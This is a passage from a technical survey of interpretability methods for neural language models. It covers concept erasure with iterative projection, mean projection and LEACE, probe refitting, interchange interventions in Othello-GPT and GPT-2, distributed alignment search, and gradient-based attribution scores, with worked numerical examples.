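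Mean projection instead deletes the direction between the class means. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared it with iterative projection for removing gender from word vectors. One mean projection did what took iterative projection 10 to 15 rounds. Adding random projections afterward reproduced iterative projection's other changes to the vectors, which suggests that its later rounds were deleting directions more or less at random. Mean projection can work poorly when a few extreme activations pull a class mean away from most of its class.

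In the six-point example, mean projection deletes the difference-of-means direction, (3, 2). This leaves $-2h_1 + 3h_2$, which averages 1 in both classes. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a property is hidden from linear probes if and only if its class means are equal, where "hidden" means that no linear probe can get a lower cross-entropy than one that ignores the activations. Equal means are sufficient because a linear probe's expected loss is never lower than it would be if every activation were replaced by its class mean. If the means are equal, that replacement makes all the activations identical, so the probe can do no better than one that ignores them.

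Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the activations least on average. For two classes with mean difference $\theta$, overall mean $\bar{h}$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \bar{h})}{\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\theta}\,\theta$$

This edit shifts each activation along the same direction as mean projection, but the size of the shift depends on the covariance-corrected score. For the six points, it subtracts $(4h_1 + h_2 - 12)/14$ times (3, 2), which moves both class means to (2.5, 2). The average squared shift is 4.18, compared with 4.22 for mean projection around the same centre.

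### Repeating the experiment on BERT

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. They erased 41 dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to its governor), 45 fine part-of-speech tags and 12 coarse ones. After erasure with any of the methods, linear probes were about as accurate as always guessing the most common label. The table gives BERT's accuracy on its own task, which was 94.12% before any edit. The second figure in each cell is its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions instead.

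| Method | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

We can't conclude anything from the dependency-label result with iterative projection, because deleting random directions did even more damage. The number of deletions helps explain this, since the method deleted 779 directions and BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. The probes' directions overlap, so they may not span the whole space, but 779 random directions almost certainly would. The control therefore probably removed the entire activation, and its score of 4.67% is what BERT would get by giving the same word every time. Elazar and colleagues had reported the same figure after deleting 820 random directions in their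 hidden-word experiment.

The results for the fine tags show how unstable iterative projection is. In the original experiment, it deleted 585 directions and left 12.31% accuracy, against 56.47% for the random control, which looked like clear evidence that the model used the tags. In the repeat, it had to delete 765 directions, and that evidence disappeared.

LEACE deleted only 45 directions for the fine tags, and accuracy fell from 94.12% to 70.96%. Deleting 45 random directions had almost no effect. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attached the correct tags and retrained, accuracy rose to 96.83%, compared with 92.23% after iterative projection. Retraining alone may account for some of that rise, since both LEACE and mean projection ended above the original accuracy. With the word hidden, which is closer to how BERT was trained, accuracy fell from 56.98% to 37.60% after LEACE and to 56.58%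 after random deletion.

This is much better evidence that BERT uses the fine tags, though each figure comes from a single run and the control is still lenient. The control deletes as many directions as LEACE does, but activations vary less along its random directions. In the hidden-word experiment, activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with their originals after LEACE removed the fine tags, and 0.97 after random deletion. LEACE therefore made a larger edit, and the size of that edit may account for some of the extra damage.

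### The layer where erasure hurts most

Erasing a property often does the most damage at a different layer from the one where a probe works best. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas linear probes for parts of speech are most accurate in earlier layers. Iterative projection did the most damage at layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. Elazar and colleagues, who subtracted the damage caused by random deletion, also found the largest effect at layer 11.

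If erasing a property from an early layer has little effect, the model may still need the property, because later layers may recompute it. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an even faster recovery. A linear probe explained 90.3% of the variance in one numerical property before erasure with LEACE and none afterward. One attention step later, a new probe explained 90.9%.

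Researchers therefore sometimes erase a property at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deleted a single direction at all 80 layers of a language model. A behaviour that the study calls derailing fell from 21 of 50 responses to 9, compared with 19 when a random direction was deleted. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at each layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations already changed by the earlier ones. This raised LLaMA-7B's loss on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletion left it at 0.69.

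Removing part-of-speech information from Pythia-6.9B raised its prediction error from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 a model could achieve by knowing only how common each word is. The loss of that information can't explain the whole increase. The edited activations were probably so unlike those from training that later layers could not process them properly. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, note that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, which is one reason to change a property instead of deleting it.

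### When the activation holds several copies

A property can also survive at the site where a researcher tried to delete it. Many studies skip the repeated rounds and delete only the direction of a trained probe. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026), for example, deletes the main direction of a probe's weights and treats the result as evidence that the model needs the property. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that such tests can't show whether a model needs the property, because the deletion does not remove it.

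Jiang gives an example with two coordinates. Let $y$ be 0 or 1, and suppose the activation holds it twice, as $h = (y, y)$. A probe that happens to use the first coordinate has the direction (1, 0). Deleting that direction gives $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a probe trained on $h'$ reads $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. The effect on the model depends on which copy its later layers use:

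| | After deleting (1, 0) | After deleting (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for $y = 0$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Activation for $y = 1$ | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Newly trained probe | Perfect | Guesses |
| Model that uses the first coordinate | Fails | Fails |
| Model that uses the second coordinate | Unaffected | Fails |

So if the output is unchanged after deleting (1, 0), that is no evidence that the model can do without $y$. If the model fails, that shows it depends on something along that direction, but $y$ itself was still available in the activation. The last column qualifies Jiang's argument. The class means are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so mean projection would delete (1, 1), which removes both copies at once. By the equal-means theorem, deleting one direction can hide any two-valued property from linear probes, but the direction a trained probe finds is usually not the one that does this.

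The refit check takes little work. After the deletion, the researcher trains a new probe on the edited activations and sees whether it still succeeds. Jiang ran this check on small models that tracked a running state, such as whether a string so far contained an odd number of ones (parity) or how deeply its brackets were nested. In a transformer trained on brackets, the new probe scored 100%, as the old one had. In 58 of 60 runs across tasks and architectures, the new probe's accuracy was within two points of the old one's.

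Jiang then used iterative projection to delete directions until linear probes failed or the budget ran out, and compared the damage with that from random subspaces of the same dimension. The table shows the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that each deletion destroyed:

| Task and model | Directions deleted | Probe directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | about 96 of 128 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
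| Brackets, small transformer | 32 of 128 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 256 of 768 | 0.89 | 0.013 |

On parity, deleting a single direction from the small models had lowered performance by less than 5%, which would have suggested that they didn't need a property they depended on heavily. In the two bracket rows, the comparison is clearer at 32 directions than at 100, because deleting 100 random directions out of 128 is itself destructive.

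The pretrained models held the property so redundantly that probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. By contrast, in one small Mamba model (a recurrent architecture), probes could no longer detect parity at that layer after 23 deletions, yet the model still solved the task. The property in these experiments is also the answer the model must give, so it must appear somewhere before the output. Part-of-speech tags are a harder case, since a model could predict words without representing the tags.

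Redundancy causes the same problem for single units. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), switching off one unit that distinguished function words from content words hardly changed a language model's predictions. But deleting the direction for that distinction, which many units shared, raised the loss 148 times as much as deleting a random direction.

### Deleting correlated features

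Repeated deletion makes it less likely that a copy of the property remains, but more likely that something else is removed too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use correlated features even when the property alone would give perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it is trained for long enough.

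In an invented version of the inference task, the first coordinate of the activation is positive when the second sentence contains a negation such as "never", and the second coordinate is positive when the sentences contradict each other. Pairs with a negation have activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), and pairs without one have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone identifies negation perfectly, with a margin of 1. But the direction (1, 1) separates the classes with a larger margin, $\sqrt{2}$, so the trained probe uses both coordinates equally.

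Deleting (1, 1) replaces the second coordinate with $(h_2 - h_1)/2$. For a model that detects contradictions from the second coordinate alone, this changes the values it uses in the four cases from 1, −1, −1 and 1 to 0, −2, 0 and 2. The model can no longer classify the two cases where the value is 0, so it performs worse after the researcher "removes negation", although it never used negation.

Mean projection would do better here because the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so it deletes only the first coordinate. The means differ only in that coordinate because contradictions are equally common with and without negation. If contradictions were more common with negation, as in real inference data, the difference of means would also tilt toward the second coordinate.

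To test this problem, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples with only one value of the unwanted property, so that the classifiers would have no reason to use it. Iterative projection should then have done no harm. But on the inference data, it reduced accuracy to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifiers used the property. Deleting random directions would not reveal the mistake, because they mostly miss the feature the classifier needs. Restoring the labels is more likely to reveal it, because knowing whether a sentence contains a negation can't replace lost information about contradiction.

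A newer eraser called SPLINCE addresses part of this problem. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it hides a property from linear probes while preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. The researcher still has to know which other information to protect.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

All three methods hide a property only from linear probes. In the XOR example, the two classes had the same mean, so LEACE would leave those activations unchanged, and a small nonlinear probe could still decode agreement perfectly.

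Real activations also keep nonlinear traces of a removed property. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found a similar result with mean projection, after which a nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6%.

Later layers can use such traces because they are nonlinear too. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applied LEACE at layer 9 of an image model while training continued. A new linear probe for the image's background had an AUROC of only 0.59 there, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The class means were equal, but the activations of each class still spread out in different directions. Within two layers, a linear probe could decode the background again. Unlike a frozen model,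 this one could adapt to the erasure during training, but passing a linear refit check at one layer still doesn't guarantee that later layers have lost the property.

Stronger erasers exist, but they are harder to use in a causal test. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduces nonlinear probes to near-chance accuracy. It erases more thoroughly when it keeps fewer dimensions, which may also discard more unrelated information. *MANCE* (2026) points out that the Obliviator method can return vectors of a different length, which researchers can't put back into the model. Belrose and colleagues doubt that a general solution is possible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, activations could hold a property in encrypted form, and no feasible probe could confirm its removal.

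## Changing a probed property to see whether the output follows

Changing a property tests a more specific prediction than erasing it. If a researcher switches the subject's number from singular to plural, the model should shift from "goes" towards "go".

One way to make the change is an interchange along a direction. The researcher runs the model on a base sentence ("The boy ...") and a source sentence ("The boys ..."), then replaces the base activation's component along a unit vector $v$ with the source's:

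$$h'_{\text{base}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

Activation patching restricted to one direction, $v$, changes only the activation's component along $v$. The later layers then compute from the new vector.

The result of an interchange depends on the direction used. In the six invented activations used earlier, the singular (4, 4) can serve as the base and the plural (1, 0) as the source. An interchange along the difference of means, (3, 2), gives about (0.1, 1.4), which is close to the plural activation (0, 1). An interchange along the covariance-corrected direction, (4, 1), gives about (0.2, 3.1). The corrected probe labels this point plural too, but the point is about 2 units from the nearest plural activation. In this example, editing along the corrected probe's direction produces a less natural activation, even though that probe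 is the better classifier.

### Editing agreement and syntax

Some early experiments edited activations by following the gradient of a probe's error instead of copying a value from another sentence. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied an LSTM language model that sometimes predicted the wrong verb form. In the sentences where it did, probes for grammatical number were already less accurate at the subject, long before the verb. So the researchers paused the network after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error. They then let the network process the rest of the sentence.

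Accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them. The test set has only 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the gains amount to 3 and 18 sentences. In "An official estimate issued in 2003", the edit reversed a slight preference for "suggest" over "suggests" and hardly changed the probabilities of the words between the subject and the verb. The edit requires the correct answer, so it can test whether the model uses the probed property but can't serve as a repair. Editing towards the wrong grammatical number, which should create errors, would have been a useful second test.

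Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, edited BERT's activations towards two different syntactic trees for the same sentence. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", both "was" and "were" are grammatical, but they imply different trees. They used gradient descent to change the activations until a probe's output matched one tree or the other, and called the results counterfactual embeddings. Their probes included Hewitt and Manning's distance and depth probes and versions of the distance probe with hidden layers.

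With the deepest distance probe, editing toward the tree for "were" raised the probability of plural verbs more than editing toward the tree for "was" did, at every layer from 4 to 21. General damage can't explain this difference, because the two edits differ only in the target tree. The depth probe also predicted syntax well, but edits based on it had no consistent effect. Edits to a version of BERT trained to answer questions also had no consistent effect, although probes decoded syntax from it accurately. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this version may not use the syntax, but acknowledge that they haven't proved it. It may also use the syntax in a form that the edits didn't change.

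Any of these edits might change more than the intended property. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, argue that this is hard or impossible to rule out when editing activations. They edit the sentence instead, for example turning the Spanish "El programador talentoso" into "La programadora talentosa", and let the model compute the new activations. Probes for gender scored above 90% on vectors for ordinary sentences, but only about 60% once the data included the altered sentences, so the probes had relied heavily on features correlated with gender. A new sentence changes activations at many sites at once, so this method can't isolate the effect of one site.

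### The board in Othello-GPT

These tests are easier to judge when researchers can work out the correct output after any edit, as they can with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, which flips the trapped discs to the other colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of the squares played. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

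Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

To test whether the model used this representation, they changed the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output was a board with one disc flipped. They repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen layer onwards, because later layers also take in information from earlier positions, which the edit doesn't change. If the model uses its representation of the board, it should predict moves that are legal on the edited board.

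Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could decode the board when each disc was labelled "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white labels. Linear probes had failed with the colour labels because a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, which is the XOR arrangement that a linear probe cannot decode. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same linear encoding, with accuracy up to 99.5%.

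With this code, a single vector addition at each layer could replace gradient descent. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 test positions, counting both illegal moves among the model's top predictions and legal moves missing from them:

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient of nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
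| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that the model uses the board, because an arbitrary disturbance would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves of a specific new position, but it doesn't show the whole mechanism. Late in the game, the model often arrives at the correct moves before the layer where probes can decode the full board. Edits still worked there, with 0.11 errors on average, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model combines the board with simpler rules that suffice when few squares are empty.

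In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered board features with up to 99% accuracy. This adds to the evidence that the board can be decoded from such models, but not to the evidence that they use it.

### Learning a direction from the effects of edits

A researcher can also skip the probe and search for a direction along which swapping activations between inputs changes the output as expected. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced this method, called distributed alignment search, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

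The researcher first writes a small program that could solve the task, with named variables such as the subject's number. The method then learns a rotation $Q$ that gives each activation new coordinates, $z = Qh$, and assigns some of these coordinates to the variable. For each pair of base and source inputs, it swaps the assigned coordinates, rotates back and lets the model finish its computation. Gradient descent adjusts $Q$, but not the model, until the output matches what the program would produce after the same swap. With one assigned coordinate, this is the interchange formula with a learned $v$.

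The usual test measures how often the model's output matches the program's on pairs that the search did not use (*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2025). The original method needs a separate search to find how many coordinates to assign, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns this number.

Geiger and colleagues found perfect matches for two variables: whether two items are equal, and whether one word entails another. But the coordinates for entailment could be split further into parts that represented which words were present. Swapping the entailment coordinates may therefore have transferred the words, with later layers recomputing the relation. A successful swap does not guarantee that the variable's name best describes what the coordinates hold.

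### Why an accurate probe can have no effect

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used distributed alignment search as a benchmark for ordinary regression probes, which predict a number $f$ from an activation. They studied how penalizing large weights affects the direction the probe finds.

Their argument uses the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Because of this, the fitting problem splits into a separate problem for each direction. If $z_j$ is the coordinate of example $j$ along one direction, and both $z$ and $f$ have mean zero, the weight $w$ on that direction minimises

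$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, f)}{\mathrm{var}(z) + \lambda/n}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares, and with $\lambda > 0$ it is ridge regression.

In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to $f$ has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma_z \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Without a penalty, dividing this covariance by the variance along the direction gives a weight of about $\sigma_f / (\sigma_z \sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as activations vary less along the direction.

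Suppose there are 8,000 examples and $f$ has a standard deviation of 1. A high-variance direction, with variance 4 and a real covariance of 0.4 with $f$, gets a weight of 0.1. An unrelated low-variance direction, with a standard deviation of 0.01, typically gets a weight of about 1.1, so it dominates the probe's weights. Setting $\lambda = 10{,}000$ reduces the high-variance direction's weight only to 0.076, but reduces the low-variance direction's weight to about 0.00009.

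As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to the covariances of the activations with $f$, so a high-variance direction unrelated to $f$ still gets almost no weight. For a probe with two classes, the weights in this limit point along the difference between the class means.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They probed for birth year at the last token of each name in layer 8, where the activation has 4,096 numbers. The prompt ended with "was born in 19", so the model's next digit gave the decade. They then swapped activations between people along each direction and measured how far the model's average predicted decade was from the true birth decade of the person whose activation was swapped in. Both losses in the table are mean squared errors.

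| Direction | Loss when predicting birth year | Loss after interchange | Variance along direction | Angle to searched direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 10^4$ | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe fits birth year best, but editing along its direction gives an interchange loss of 13.7, the same as making no edit. That direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that distributed alignment search found. The ridge probe roughly halves the interchange loss and its direction is much closer to the one from the search, although it was trained only on birth years and the interchange results were used only to select $\lambda$. Too strong a penalty made the edits worse again.

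Held-out testing would have revealed the problem on Llama. On an 80/20 split, the unpenalised probe's prediction loss rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the held-out data, where the ridge probe's loss was 0.28. But held-out testing would have missed the problem in the study's other test, which used a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process. The unpenalised probe decoded about ten times better than the ridge probe even on held-out data, yet steering along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing $\lambda$ by the effect of interventions instead of by accuracy.

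Even the best edit on Llama had a loss of 6.4, so it missed the source's decade by about 2.5 decades (root mean square). Some of that error may come from people whose birth years Llama hasn't learned. The study also measured interchange losses on the same data it used to train the search and choose $\lambda$, which probably understates the loss most for the searched direction. The formula covers only regression, whereas most probes are logistic.

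### Which parts of a direction carry its effect

Even if a direction does affect the output, the components most aligned with it may not be responsible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They used a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B and a dictionary of 16,384 features. The model judged statements true or false after an instruction to answer deceptively, and the researchers counted how many answers flipped when they removed different parts of the activation:

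| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that rank high on both probe alignment and output gradient | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Alignment is a poor guide because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature with direction $d_i$ and activity $f_i$ adds $f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$ to the score of a probe with weights $w$, so a perfectly aligned feature adds nothing when it is inactive. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, changing 16 features flipped 17.6% of answers.

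These are removals, so they don't test whether the output follows a chosen new value. In one run with the 12.1% set, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False". Removing evidence of truth would likely produce this pattern, but so would any general push towards "False".

The choice of penalty also affects which features rank as most important. The researchers fitted logistic probes with different penalties, and all of them reached at least 98% training accuracy. The unpenalised probe and the most heavily penalised one shared only about 4 of their 30 most important features.

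### Edits that work through an unused pathway

An interchange can also change the output as predicted without showing how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that a direction needs two properties for this. It has to differ between base and source, and changing it must be able to affect the output. A misleading direction can get these properties from two unrelated parts:

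$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\big)$$

The disconnected part differs between the inputs but has no effect on later layers. The dormant part would affect the output if it changed, but it normally stays nearly constant.

Their smallest example takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, an interchange along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A direction that carried the input would produce exactly the same output, but this edit leaves $h_3$ unchanged and uses $h_2$, which is always zero in normal operation.

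Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the layer 8 MLP contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for this name order both inside that MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8.

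The MLP step's 3,072 hidden values pass through a matrix that outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. This allowed the researchers to remove the disconnected part of the learned direction and repeat the interchange. For the residual stream, they treated as disconnected whatever three attention heads that copy the name do not read. The table shows how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where anything above 100% means that on average it preferred the wrong one:

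| Site | Learned direction | Disconnected part removed | Whole activation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP step | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. The researchers also found an effective direction inside the MLP step after replacing the step's weights with random ones, so a successful interchange there can't show that the step learned to represent name order. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem because every update at a position passes through it, so an earlier signal can't bypass the edit.

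Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that real representations often extend into dimensions that later layers ignore, so a direction isn't necessarily false if its effect disappears when those dimensions are removed. Their counterexample is the direction (0, 0, 1) in the small network, which reads $h_3$. Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 5, the full direction gives 5 but the remaining part gives 1.8, so the check would reject a direction that everyone agrees is faithful.

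But this result depends on leaving the remaining part at its shorter length. Rescaling it to a unit vector, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, makes the output 5, and the faithful direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because its remaining part lies along the same line. A network with a single output number is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

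The two groups also read the GPT-2 result differently. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find any structure. They note that a preference can fall by half without changing behaviour, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's usual preference is much stronger, at about 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% would take it to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the same signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Reporting both the fall in preference and how often the answer changes would show which claim a result supports.

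Makelov and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to change the facts a model gives, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues criticise this experiment for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. A direction fitted that way may do no more than produce the source's answer, so they recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

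The groups agree that the information is in the residual stream after layer 8. Interchanging activations along a single direction there changed the answer in about 70% of cases in Wu and colleagues' experiments and 74.8% in Makelov and colleagues'.

The objection also applies to the birth-year experiment. Emneby and colleagues argue that they limited the risk by copying only values that the source activation had along the direction. But the interchange in the small network also copies only values that the source had, and it still produces hidden values that no input would produce. A better defence is that Emneby and colleagues edited the residual stream.

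## Computing attribution scores

Probing and interchange experiments start from a property that the researcher chooses in advance, whereas feature attribution starts from an output and assigns scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to the input features or internal units. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this problem has no single solution, because there are $n$ unknown scores and only one output to explain. Each method chooses a solution using different assumptions, so scores from different methods mean different things.

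### What the user has to choose

The first step is to choose which number to explain. For the boy sentence it could be the probability of "goes", or its logit, which is the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability. When the model is confident, the probability changes very little as the logits change. With only two possible words, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to the difference between their logits is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Gradient scores for the confident prediction would therefore be about 25 times smaller. To avoid this, *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) computes scores for the value before the softmax.

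Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) note in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that logits have a drawback too, because scores for a single logit miss components that work by suppressing competing words. Explaining the logit of "goes" minus the logit of "go" partly solves this. The difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a component can get a positive score by raising the logit of "goes" or lowering the logit of "go".

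The user also chooses which units to score, which may be pixels, words or internal units such as neurons. A word enters BERT as 768 numbers, so most gradient methods produce 768 scores per word, and the user has to combine them. Adding them preserves the total. Early work on images instead used the largest absolute score among a pixel's three colour channels, which discards the sign.

Most methods also need a reference input $x'$ to represent the absence of a feature. Common choices are a black image and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. The last thing to choose is the attribution method.

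### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output $f$ with respect to one feature:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in that feature. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradients for all features.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the size of the feature, or more generally by its distance from the reference:

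$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The original version has $x' = 0$. The score estimates how much the output changes when the feature moves from its reference value to its actual value, assuming a constant slope. For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the assumption holds, and the score is exactly $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$.

Because neural networks are not linear, the estimate can be too low or too high. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the score is also zero. For the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, the score can be too high. At $x = 1.1$ the output is only 0.1, but the slope is 1, so the score is 1.1.

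Sundararajan and colleagues therefore average the slope over the straight line from the reference to the input, a method they call integrated gradients:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the first example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

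This agreement holds in general, and the property is called completeness:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, a point moves along the line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating each term over $\alpha$ gives one feature's score, so the scores sum to the total change in the output. This property, called completeness, lets a user read the scores as shares of a total, but it does not determine how to divide the total.

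In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points, which takes $m$ gradient computations. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, and they recommend checking the sum and adding points if the error is larger. They needed 100 to 1,000 points for a translation system. For a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the scores showed that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

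### Scores from deleted inputs

Occlusion replaces one feature with its reference value and measures the drop in the output:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

Scoring features by deleting them one at a time requires only forward passes, one for each feature plus one for the original input. Each score describes the effect of deleting that feature while every other feature stays in place. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) cautions that such results hold only for the particular features deleted and the replacement used.

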